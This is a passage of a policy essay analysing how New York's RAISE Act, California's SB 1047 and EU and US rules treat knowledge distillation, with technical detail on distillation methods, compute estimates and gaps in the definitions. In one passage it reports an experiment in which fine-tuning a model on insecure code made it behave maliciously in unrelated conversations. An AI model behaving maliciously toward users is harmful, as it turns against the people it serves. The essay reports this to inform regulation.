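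- Thinking Machines treats the token score as a reward and runs it through existing reinforcement learning code, which it says can take a one-line change.
- *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to distil a model at an earlier stage of training.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that earlier projects usually reused reinforcement learning code, but that DeepSeek compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary because single-token scores made training unstable. These methods are all meant to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. If a law covered only supervised learning, whether it applied could depend on how engineers chose to handle noise in training.

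Many projects also mix methods. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) starts with 20,000 teacher-written solutions, then switches to the student's own attempts. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) finds that training on stored student attempts often works better than generating new ones throughout. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes software that lets users combine a teacher's guidance with ordinary rewards in one training run.

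### What it costs

*Qwen3 Technical Report* has the clearest comparison of training compute. The researchers took a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on text from teacher models and scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. They then continued training it in two ways, using only mathematics and coding problems.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
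| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

At an illustrative $3 per GPU hour, distillation would have cost $5,400 and reinforcement learning about $54,000. Qwen's two teacher models scored 81.4 and 85.7 on AIME 2024, so the student scored 7 to 11 points lower. The 1,800 hours don't include the earlier training on teachers' text, the student's original training or the creation of the teacher. A company starting from nothing would have to pay for all of these, but one that already has a teacher and a decent small model could ignore most of them.

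Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with a Qwen model of the same size. It first fine-tuned the student on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model, which brought its AIME 2024 score to 60 per cent. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 steps. The company estimates that reaching 70 per cent with more fine-tuning would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computing, but it extrapolated the fine-tuning figure instead of measuring it. It counts about 1.7 × 10^20 operations for the on-policy stage, including the teacher's work. Roughly 600,000 such runs would add up to 10^26 operations.

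### A teacher that only gives grades

In reinforcement learning, the grader can be another AI model. For some tasks in Qwen3's training, an older model with 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each response by comparing it with a reference answer. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained the model to judge its own attempts.

A judge model transfers much less information than an on-policy teacher. A pass or fail grade carries at most one bit for a whole attempt, which can be thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of contest problems. Most researchers would probably call training on these grades reinforcement learning, not distillation. But a grade is still an output of the judge, and over millions of attempts the student can absorb the judge's preferences. A definition that covered any use of one model's output to train another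 would include this kind of training.

### Teachers that are no larger than their students

Distillation is best known as a way to train a small, cheap copy of a huge model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) found that many leading developers now also use it to combine several specialised versions of one model. These versions act as teachers and are usually the same size as the student model they train.

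To build DeepSeek-V4, for example, the developers trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each starting from the same base model. They then used on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers to combine the specialists' skills in a single student. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The larger of the two resulting models has 1.6 trillion parameters and is DeepSeek's flagship, not a lesser copy of another model.

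A model can also serve as its own teacher. Hugging Face describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, gives its model a hint about the desired behaviour and uses the hinted version as the teacher. The student is the same model without the hint, and it learns to behave as if it had the hint. LMSYS reports using a similar approach to shorten a model's reasoning while preserving its performance.

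The teacher can even be smaller than the student. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, wanted to improve a model with 8 billion parameters using only models with 4 billion. They took a small model that reinforcement learning had made good at mathematics and subtracted the token scores of the same model before that training. The difference represents roughly what the training had taught it. They added this difference to the large model's own scores to create an artificial teacher:

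teacher's scores = large model's scores + α × (small expert's scores − small original's scores)

The setting α controls the strength of the correction. The method needs token scores from all the models involved. The large student's average on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0 to 51.8, above the small expert's 48.8. In the same comparison, ordinary supervised fine-tuning from the expert had already brought the student to 45.7, so most of this gain didn't depend on the new technique. On programming tests, the student improved from 57.6 to 60.9, just below the expert's 61.5.

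### Distillation by accident

Language models learn mostly from web pages, and other language models wrote some of those pages. *DeepSeek-R1* says that its base model's training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added deliberately. But some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and the report says the base model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly.

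Training on another model's output by accident can't be distinguished mathematically from deliberate distillation, because in both cases a student learns to predict tokens that another model wrote, using the same loss. The amount of model-written text doesn't distinguish them either. DeepSeek's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If one in a thousand came from another model, that would be 14.8 billion tokens. A deliberate set of 800,000 samples would contain only 4 billion tokens if the samples averaged 5,000 tokens each, which is an invented but plausible length.

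A student model presumably learns much less from model-written answers scattered across the web than from a concentrated set of checked solutions. But any distinction between the two must depend on something outside the training algorithm, such as whether the developer chose the teacher model or knew where the text came from. A developer that scrapes billions of pages often cannot know the source, because web pages rarely identify which model wrote them.

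### What counts as larger

Comparing the sizes of two models used to be easy because each model used all its parameters for every token. Many recent models instead have a "mixture of experts" design, with many groups of parameters and a small component called a router that picks a few groups to process each token. The size of these models can therefore be measured by their total parameters or by the much smaller number active for each token. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active at a time.

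The two counts can disagree about which model is larger. The table shows four cases from published work, with parameters in billions.

| Teacher | Student | Total, teacher and student | Active, teacher and student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 70B | 671 and 70 | 37 and 70 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-4B | 30 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32 and 235 | 32 and 22 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 235 and 30 | 22 and 3 |

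Only the last pair, from *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), gives the same result for total and active parameters. In the first two pairs, the teacher has more total parameters than the student but fewer active ones. In the third, the teacher has fewer total parameters but more active ones. Alibaba's researchers used QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model, to write candidate solutions, then used a filtered selection of them to begin the reasoning training of their new flagship model.

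Total and active parameters are both defensible measures of a model's size. Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs and are the figure most people quote. Active parameters determine how much computing it takes to process a token, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token uses active parameters. Pretraining the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, therefore took about 10^25 operations. Mistakenly using its total of 1.6 trillion parameters would give about 3 × 10^26, which would wrongly put it over the legal threshold for a frontier model.

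Neither total nor active parameter count reliably shows which model is more capable. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 base model has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, while its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, has 671 billion, with 37 billion active. Yet the newer model scores higher on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. If the newer model were the teacher and the older one the student, the teacher would be more capable but smaller.

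## New York's definition of knowledge distillation, clause by clause

The original RAISE Act, in the final text published by the New York State Senate, defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger AI model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". However much the new model learned from the existing one, the definition did not cover techniques other than supervised learning, or training that produced a model as large as the existing one.

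### What the clause was for

Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, said on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* in 2025 that the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek". He expected other companies, especially overseas, to train cheap models on expensive ones and so create similar dangers without reaching 10^26 operations. Without the clause, he said, the bill would cover only models that crossed the main threshold by themselves.

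A supporter's post on the forum LessWrong, *NY State has a new frontier model bill quick takes*, calls this the bill's biggest difference from SB 1047 and similar bills. SB 1047 would have covered some expensive modifications of large models. Bores said the New York clause was about using one model to train another, not about modifying a model after training.

The clause also applied to AI companies' own products. Developers often distil their flagship models into smaller, cheaper ones, and MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples.

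### The $5 million test

A distilled model counted as a frontier model if its teacher met the main definition (more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million) and its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, so the clause covered student models trained with just over a twentieth of the computing in the main definition.

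Training such a student did not by itself create any duties. The Act imposed duties only on a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent a total of more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Compute for distilled models counted towards the total. Bores pointed out that a company could reach that total with 20 distillations at $5 million each.

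Compute cost covered only "the final training run of a model". Legislators presumably wanted to exclude experiments and failed runs, but the phrase is hard to apply to distillation because developers often train a student model in stages.

Suppose a company spends $7 million training a small model on ordinary text, then $1 million training it on a teacher's answers. The compute cost is $8 million if the final training run includes everything that went into the released model, and $1 million if it includes only the last stage. The broader reading is better, because the Act referred to the cost of the model, not the cost of distilling it. But Bores and MultiState both described the $5 million as money spent on the distillation, and a developer could have quoted them to support the narrower reading. Under that reading, the clause would have covered very little. The Qwen researchers' on-policy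 stage, for example, would have cost only about $5,400.

It is also unclear whether the cost of generating the teacher's outputs counted. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters generates 3 trillion tokens, and a student with 100 billion parameters trains on those and 2 trillion others. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. The teacher and the student therefore each use 3 × 10^24 operations, which cost $3 million at the same price. The student's compute cost is $6 million if the teacher's work counts and $3 million if it does not.

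The computing used to run the teacher model probably did not count toward the $5 million threshold, because the teacher generated its outputs before the student's training run began. Earlier drafts, such as the New York State Senate's version of March 2025, referred to computing "used in training a model", which left more room to include it, but legislators narrowed the phrase on 9 June. But in on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's attempts during the training run, so that computing would have counted. A developer close to the threshold could have stayed below it by generating the teacher's outputs in advance.

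### "Any supervised learning technique"

This phrase clearly covered fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers and the older method of matching the teacher's probabilities. It did not cover reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's attempts. Whether it covered on-policy distillation depended on how engineers implemented it.

The term "supervised learning" left another possible gap. Researchers usually call a language model's main training on raw text "self-supervised", because the next word in the text serves as the answer and nobody has to label anything. A developer could have mixed a trillion tokens of a teacher model's output into that stage and said that it had used no supervised learning on them. The argument is weak, since the student learns to predict the teacher's words with the same loss as in fine-tuning, but the Act did not define supervised learning,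 and textbooks often treat self-supervised learning as a separate category.

The attorney general could not have settled any of this from outside the company, because two student models with identical scores may have learned by different methods. The evidence would be in the developer's code and training logs. The Act required large developers to keep their safety protocols and test results until five years after a model's deployment ended, but did not require them to keep training records.

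### "The output of a larger artificial intelligence model"

"Output" was the broadest word in the definition, and it suited current practice. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation is now commonly used to create synthetic training data, which differs somewhat from the original 2015 technique. A definition limited to a teacher model's probabilities would have excluded much of this practice.

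The Act set no minimum amount of output, so a developer whose web data happened to include a few thousand of a rival's answers had literally used the output of a larger model. The attorney general probably could not have won on that basis, because a distilled model had to be "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", and "applying" suggests a deliberate act. A developer would have had a weaker defence if it knew its web data was full of such answers and preferred the data for that reason.

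Proving that a model's teacher qualified would have required evidence from two companies. The teacher's owner can see which customers requested millions of answers, but not how they used them. The student's developer knows how it used the answers, but may not know whether the teacher qualified, because developers rarely publish their training compute. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, names xAI's Grok 3 as probably the only model trained with more than 10^26 operations as of June 2025. If so, almost no distilled model at the time could have met the definition. Bores thought the bill would not cover DeepSeek's V3 for the same reason, as he took its teacher to be OpenAI's o1.

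### "A smaller artificial intelligence model"

The Act did not specify whether to compare models by total or active parameters. The choice can reverse which model counts as larger, as it does for DeepSeek-R1 and its Llama student. A court would probably have used total parameters, which is what people usually mean by a model's size.

That would have given developers an easy way to avoid the definition. In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can add experts that the router almost never selects. These experts take up memory but add little computation per token, and they could make a student larger than its teacher by total parameter count.

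A laboratory that distils its own flagship model knows the size of both models, but a company that distils a rival's closed model often does not know that model's size. The company therefore might not have been able to tell whether its training was knowledge distillation. The attorney general would have had to get the figure from the rival, which may well regard it as a trade secret.

### "Similar or equivalent capabilities"

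Outsiders could have tested this part of the definition by giving both models the same problems, but the Act named no benchmark or score. Most people would call DeepSeek's larger student, with 91 per cent of its teacher's mathematics score, similar to the teacher, but not the smallest one, with 36 per cent. It is unclear whether a student at 70 per cent would count as similar, or one that matches its teacher in mathematics but knows much less about everything else.

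Bores, the bill's sponsor, described on a podcast a student with similar performance and "as broad performance as that original" model. The definition did not mention breadth, and a court would give little weight to a sponsor's podcast remark, but his description fits the plural "capabilities".

In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, Mowshowitz wondered how many distillations would both cost more than $5 million and produce similar capabilities. He asked OpenAI's o3-pro, and its answer was that there were probably none in June 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but Haiku is a hard case to classify because whether a company's small model is close enough to its large one to be "similar" depends on which tasks the tester picks.

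A strict reading of the phrase would also have excluded a student more capable than its teacher, since superior capabilities are neither "similar" nor "equivalent". A court would probably have rejected that reading, because it would have exempted the most capable students.

### One generation only

A student qualified as a frontier model only if its teacher was a frontier model "as defined in paragraph (a)", which contained the main definition. Paragraph (b) covered distilled models. Without the cross-reference, a student that qualified under paragraph (b) could itself have been a qualifying teacher, so its own students could have counted as frontier models too, and so on indefinitely.

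Every version of the bill had this cross-reference, but only the last had the $5 million minimum for distilled models. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post, who had opened an older version on the Senate's website, asked where Mowshowitz had found the minimum. The reader feared that without it, the bill could affect a hedge fund that had trained $100 million worth of specialised models and whose intern then spent a couple of hundred dollars distilling Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

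The reader added that, because of the cross-reference, this depended on whether Behemoth itself had used more than 10^26 operations. If the intern had distilled a smaller model that had itself been distilled from Behemoth, the result would not have been a frontier model in any version. Without these two limits, every cheap model distilled from Behemoth, directly or through other models, could have qualified.

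The hedge fund was at less risk than the reader thought, because the early June version, also on the New York State Senate's site, put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer. To meet that definition, a developer had to have spent more than $5 million on at least one frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total. Unless the fund's specialised models were themselves frontier models, only the intern's few hundred dollars would have counted. The lack of a minimum cost for distilled models mattered more to companies that were already large developers, because their duties would have extended to every cheap student model they deployed.

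Once legislators had added the $5 million minimum, the cross-reference was much less necessary, since a student of a student would also have had to cost more than that to be covered. They kept it, so the distillation clause doesn't cover a student of a student, even one that cost more than $5 million.

### Six cases

In each of these cases, the original teacher is a flagship that meets the main definition, and the student is available in New York.

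Suppose a large laboratory fine-tunes a smaller model on its flagship's answers. The final training run costs $8 million, and the smaller model scores within a few points of the flagship. The Act would have covered the smaller model, so the laboratory would have needed a safety protocol for it and would have had to report incidents involving it. The laboratory could have disputed only whether the two models' capabilities were similar, and its own advertising might have shown that they were.

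If the laboratory had instead trained the same student by reinforcement learning, with the flagship grading its attempts, the student would not have been a frontier model, even with the same cost, size and scores, because reinforcement learning is not supervised learning. Developers often start with some supervised training on a teacher's answers, however. In that case the attorney general could have argued that distillation had produced the model, but the Act did not specify how much of the training had to be supervised.

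A start-up that spends $6 million distilling a rival's flagship model has no duties under the statute, however the money is split between the training run and the rival's fee for the answers. If the fee is $2 million, the training run costs $4 million and the student is not a frontier model. If the whole sum pays for the run, the student can be a frontier model, but the start-up is still $94 million short of the spending that would make it a large developer.

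This result is awkward because DeepSeek inspired the clause. Labenz recalled that DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3. A company that spent that much on each model it distilled from a qualifying flagship would have needed 17 such models before the Act applied to it, unless it had also trained expensive models of its own. Bores was too confident when he told Labenz that a future DeepSeek would have to meet all the bill's requirements.

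A model distilled from a distilled model would also have fallen outside the definition of a frontier model. Suppose a laboratory distils its flagship into a medium-sized model for $8 million, then distils that model into a small one for $6 million. The medium-sized model is a frontier model, but the small one is not, because its teacher qualifies only under paragraph (b). A laboratory could have exploited this with a cheap intermediate model that did little more than reword the flagship's answers. A court might have treated the two distillations as one if the intermediate model had no other use.

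Suppose instead that a laboratory spends $20 million training a new model on the flagship's answers, and the new model is the same size as the flagship. This is not knowledge distillation, because the new model is not smaller, and its training costs too little to meet the main definition. The result could be different if the new model began as a copy of the flagship, because the flagship's training would then arguably count as part of the new model's.

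The last student is much weaker than the flagship at mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but just as good at explaining why a culture of a dangerous pathogen has failed. The attorney general could have argued that, in a law about critical harm, the relevant capabilities are those that could cause it. That makes sense as policy, but the text compared the two models' capabilities in general, so the Act probably would not have covered this student. This is the worst of the six failures, because the student keeps the kind of skill the law was most meant to address.

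The attorney general had another argument against large laboratories. The Act defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model, except for purposes such as training or evaluating that model. Using a flagship to teach a different model was arguably deploying the flagship, and so subject to the ban on unreasonable risk. A laboratory that used its flagship to make a dangerous student could therefore have violated the ban even if the student was not a frontier model. This argument would not have worked against the start-up, because the ban applied only to large developers.

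### Were start-ups caught?

In *New York's RAISE Act*, a paper for the law firm BurgherGray, John Eden calls the clause a "trap". His example is a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and must then write safety protocols for disasters with 100 victims.

Eden's example is wrong because a company with $30 million could not ordinarily have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. He combines the signed Act's distillation clause with the $500 million revenue threshold that legislators had agreed to add later, but that threshold would also have exempted the start-up. He writes in the same paper that the Act applies to large developers and that the start-up has far less than $500 million in revenue.

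Others make similar mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists spending $5 million on distillation among the criteria for a large developer. The AI Alliance's *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses*, a campaign page, says the Act would regulate developers who spend more than $5 million on a frontier model or a distilled one. The older drafts may explain the confusion. They put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer, but joined it to the $100 million requirement with "and". *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) makes a different error by leaving the $5 million minimum out of its description of the bill as passed.

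Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* correctly distinguishes the model test from the developer test. The law firm Jones Walker states in *New York's RAISE Act* (National Law Review, 2026) that "knowledge distillation alone doesn't trigger coverage". Bores repeatedly told Labenz that the $100 million threshold was separate.

Mowshowitz goes further. When Brianna January of the industry group Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", he replied that exactly none of them would have to do anything. He was nearly right, though there could have been two rare exceptions. The Act valued computing at market prices, so a start-up with very large cloud credits could arguably have passed $100 million without having that much cash. The Act also treated anyone who acquired full intellectual property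 rights to a frontier model as the large developer, so a start-up that bought a distilled frontier model outright from a large laboratory would have taken on the laboratory's duties, however little it had spent on training.

### The critics' better arguments

The AI Alliance, a group of more than 190 organisations that promotes open AI development, also argued that developers who release their models openly would have to predict the risks of every smaller model that other people distilled from them. The Act partly supports this argument, because a large developer's protocol had to describe tests of whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Since an expensive student counted as a frontier model, those tests had to cover students that other companies might make.

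But the Alliance overstates the burden when it describes developers as "bearing the risks taken by other actors". The developer had to test for the danger and adopt appropriate safeguards, and the wording on frontier models did not cover student models that cost less than $5 million. The burden would still have been difficult for open developers, who cannot recall their models.

The Alliance's other complaint, that the Act relied on spending and ignored capability, is stronger. Labenz described an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code for about $25. The model became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The experiment did not involve distillation, but it shows that a change costing a tiny fraction of $5 million can greatly alter a model's behavior. But the spending thresholds protected start-ups, so a test based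 on capability alone would have burdened many of the small developers the Alliance wanted to spare.

### Other ways to write it

The legislature could have repaired parts of the definition without abandoning it. Three possible changes are:

- Replace "supervised learning technique" with "any training method that deliberately uses" a frontier model or its output, and remove the requirement that the student be smaller.
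- Replace "similar or equivalent capabilities" with a similar ability to cause critical harm through one of the listed pathways.
- Delete "as defined in paragraph (a)", so that students of students qualify, but keep the $5 million minimum.

The table applies each change separately to the six cases. "Yes" means that the student would be a frontier model.

| Case | Original wording | Any method or size | Dangerous ability | Any generation |
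|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own flagship, $8 million | Yes | Yes | Only if the dangerous ability survives | Yes |
| Same student, reinforcement learning | No | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up, $6 million | Possibly, but no duties | Possibly, but no duties | Possibly, but no duties | Possibly, but no duties |
| Student of a student | No | No | No | Yes |
| Student of equal size | No | Yes | No | No |
| Weaker student with one dangerous skill | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |

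A definition that covered every method would remove the disputes about supervised learning and parameter counts, but it would also include ordinary projects that use a frontier model to grade a few answers. Drafters could require the teacher's contribution to be "substantial", but there is no agreed way to measure how much of a student's ability came from its teacher.

The test of dangerous ability is closest to the law's purpose, but a developer would have to test a student's skill with pathogens or cyberattacks before it knew whether the law applied, and some developers would prefer not to run those tests. Legislators could reduce that problem by presuming that a student has its teacher's dangerous abilities unless the developer's tests show otherwise.

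Covering every generation would stop developers from using intermediate models to avoid the law, but it could also cover models much weaker than the flagship. If each student kept 90 per cent of its teacher's score, each might count as similar to its teacher, yet the fifth would have only 59 per cent of the flagship's score. Developers would also have to trace a teacher's ancestry, which is often impossible when another company made the teacher.

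None of these changes would give the start-up any duties, because they don't change the definition of a large developer. To cover a future company like DeepSeek, legislators would have had to impose some duties on any company that trained a distilled frontier model. That would have made Eden's complaint about start-ups correct, though a duty only to report serious incidents would cost a start-up far less than the full safety protocol in his example.

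## Counting training compute instead of naming distillation

New York's negotiators dropped the distillation clause instead of repairing it, and kept the compute threshold. Under the amended RAISE Act, a distilled model is therefore a frontier model only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations, the same test that applies to any other foundation model. The compute used to train the teacher model does not count toward that total.

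Besides the original training run, the total in the New York State Senate's text includes any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

### Working out the total

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a student with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. If training its teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations, only the teacher is a frontier model. A company could train 15 such students with 10^26 operations, and each would be far below the threshold.

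Officials can check an estimate like this against hardware records. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act, also allow developers to estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. On Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the student would need about 3.5 million chip-hours. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours, which is hard to hide in a cloud provider's invoices.

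The rule of thumb works less well for reinforcement learning, because a model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. If a developer generates eight attempts at each problem, at two operations per parameter per token, and trains only on the best, each token in the training set requires 8 × 2 + 6 = 22 operations per parameter, nearly four times the usual estimate of 6. New York's definition does not mention discarded attempts but is most naturally read to include them, so a developer close to the threshold would need this fuller count.

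### Fine-tuning inherits, distillation does not

Suppose a company releases the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. One start-up uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune it to answer customer complaints. Another uses 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train new weights on the model's answers.

The fine-tuned model may count as having used 2 × 10^26 operations, because it contains the original model's weights. The distilled model counts as having used 6.3 × 10^24, although its maker did 630 times as much computing as the start-up that did the fine-tuning. Both models get most of their ability from the same training run, but the distilled model's total leaves out that run's compute.

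The definition ends by referring to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". How those words are read determines whether even the fine-tuned model's compute total includes the original training run. On a broad reading, the total includes all the compute in the model's history, whoever paid for it. On a narrow reading, "the developer" limits the total to one company's own compute. The table applies both readings to four cases.

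| Case | Whole history | Developer's own computing |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory adds 2 × 10^25 operations to its own model, which took 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Start-up adds 10^22 to an open model that took 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 |
| Company adds 3 × 10^25 to an open model that took 8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Laboratory trains a new 70-billion-parameter student on its flagship's answers | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

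The broad reading fits the text better because the definition refers to "the original training run" without specifying whose, and a "preceding foundation model" can easily be someone else's.

This probably does not give small companies any duties, because a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. The start-up used 10^22 operations, too few to meet it. The attorney general could argue that the start-up also "used" the original run by building on it, but that is a strained reading of the word.

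In the third case, the finished model is a frontier model under the broad reading, but neither company used more than 10^26 operations on it, so it has no frontier developer and apparently nobody has to publish a transparency report about it. The choice of reading matters most to a company that is already a frontier developer because of another model. If it fine-tuned a rival's open flagship model and released the result, it would have to publish a report under the broad reading but not the narrow one.

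The fourth case has the same result either way. The attorney general could argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the flagship, but distillation doesn't change the flagship's weights.

A laboratory could also make a small model by deleting half of its flagship's parameters and retraining the rest on the flagship's answers. This modifies a preceding foundation model, so all the compute used to train the flagship counts toward the small model's total. If the laboratory started from random weights instead, none of the flagship's compute would count, even if the resulting model had the same size and scores. Starting from random weights usually takes more compute, but a large laboratory could easily do it to avoid the law.

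### California's abandoned capability test

An early version of SB 1047, from March 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance capabilities as assessed by commonly used benchmarks", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A student model trained with less compute would have been covered if it matched a flagship model's performance, whether it learned by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or any other method.

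The difficulty was deciding what the student had to match. The committee's analysis notes that the words "in 2024" had stayed in the definition by mistake and that Senator Wiener had agreed to remove them. With the year included, the student would have been compared with what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, a fixed level that models that cost less and less to train would have reached. Without the year, the level would presumably have risen as training methods improved, so a student equal to an old flagship model could have fallen outside the law while remaining just as dangerous.

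MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports critics' concern that the bill would gradually cover smaller models with similar general capability. Wiener replaced the capability test with a cost threshold, so that to be covered, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing.

Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected that the bill had previously become stricter over time and would now become weaker. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the dollar figure was already the effective threshold. But he expected little practical effect, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. He also thought the change made it obvious that the bill would not burden small businesses.

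The capability test had a more basic problem. The March version required developers to make a safety determination before training began, when there were no benchmark scores. A company training a student model would have had to predict how well the model would perform to find out whether the law applied.

Under the same amendments, a model stopped being a "derivative" of the original once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the computing used to train the original, and responsibility then passed to the fine-tuner. Developers who let others fine-tune their models had to give them enough information to calculate this threshold. The final bill instead set the threshold at a $10 million investment. Either threshold would have been clearer to a fine-tuner than New York's phrase.

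### The European presumption

The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The legal test, however, is whether the model has capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) can use benchmark results to argue that its model does not. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

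The guidelines also count computing that New York's definition probably leaves out. If a model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the operations used to generate that data, even for samples it discarded. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count the operations for all 100.

This can make a large difference to a distilled model. Suppose a flagship with 500 billion active parameters generated 5 trillion of the student's 15 trillion training tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that took 5 × 10^24 operations. Including them raises the student's total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.13 × 10^25, just over the European threshold. If the flagship generated twice as many tokens and the developer discarded half, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25.

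The provider does not have to count the computing used to train the teacher, because the guidelines exclude "parent" models used in distillation. The flagship's 3 × 10^26 operations therefore do not count toward the student's total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge, describes the guidelines as including the original model's computing in the total for a distilled version, which seems to conflict with the exclusion.

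The summary may be referring to a different passage, which is more useful to regulators. In it, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, including distillation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A laboratory's distilled version of its own flagship could then legally be the same model and carry the same duties. The passage is compatible with the exclusion if a student with its own large pre-training run counts as a new model and one developed from the flagship's run does not. This distinction is not explicit in the guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

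Synthetic data has its own loophole. Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because it may be impossible to tell that data apart from other public text. The student's developer could therefore publish the flagship's 5 trillion tokens and bring the student's total compute back below 10^25. Few developers are likely to try this, because it would give their competitors an expensive data set.

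A developer that distils a rival's closed model knows how many tokens it bought but not how many parameters the rival's model has, so it can only estimate the operations used to generate those tokens. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size is more than enough to put this student model on the wrong side of the compute threshold.

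Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The customer-service start-up uses far less than that. If the original figure is secret and the company cannot estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, though the guidelines add systemic-risk duties if those applied to the original model.

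The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as the leading ones or to have as much impact. It can act unprompted or after a warning from its panel of scientists. This power is the closest thing in current law to SB 1047's abandoned test, but it avoids much of that test's uncertainty. A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission notifies it, so it does not have to guess whether an official will find its model too capable.

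But designation compares a model with the current frontier, which under the guidelines is not a fixed level of capability. A student that equals last year's flagship might be well behind this year's. If last year's flagship could help someone make a pathogen, the student may be able to as well, yet each new flagship could make it harder for the Commission to justify designating the student.

### A US export rule

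The federal government briefly took another approach to models built on open weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models. As the law firm Perkins Coie explains, it covered a closed model built on an open one if the developer had added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25 per cent. The rule therefore did not cover a model that a company made by lightly fine-tuning public weights.

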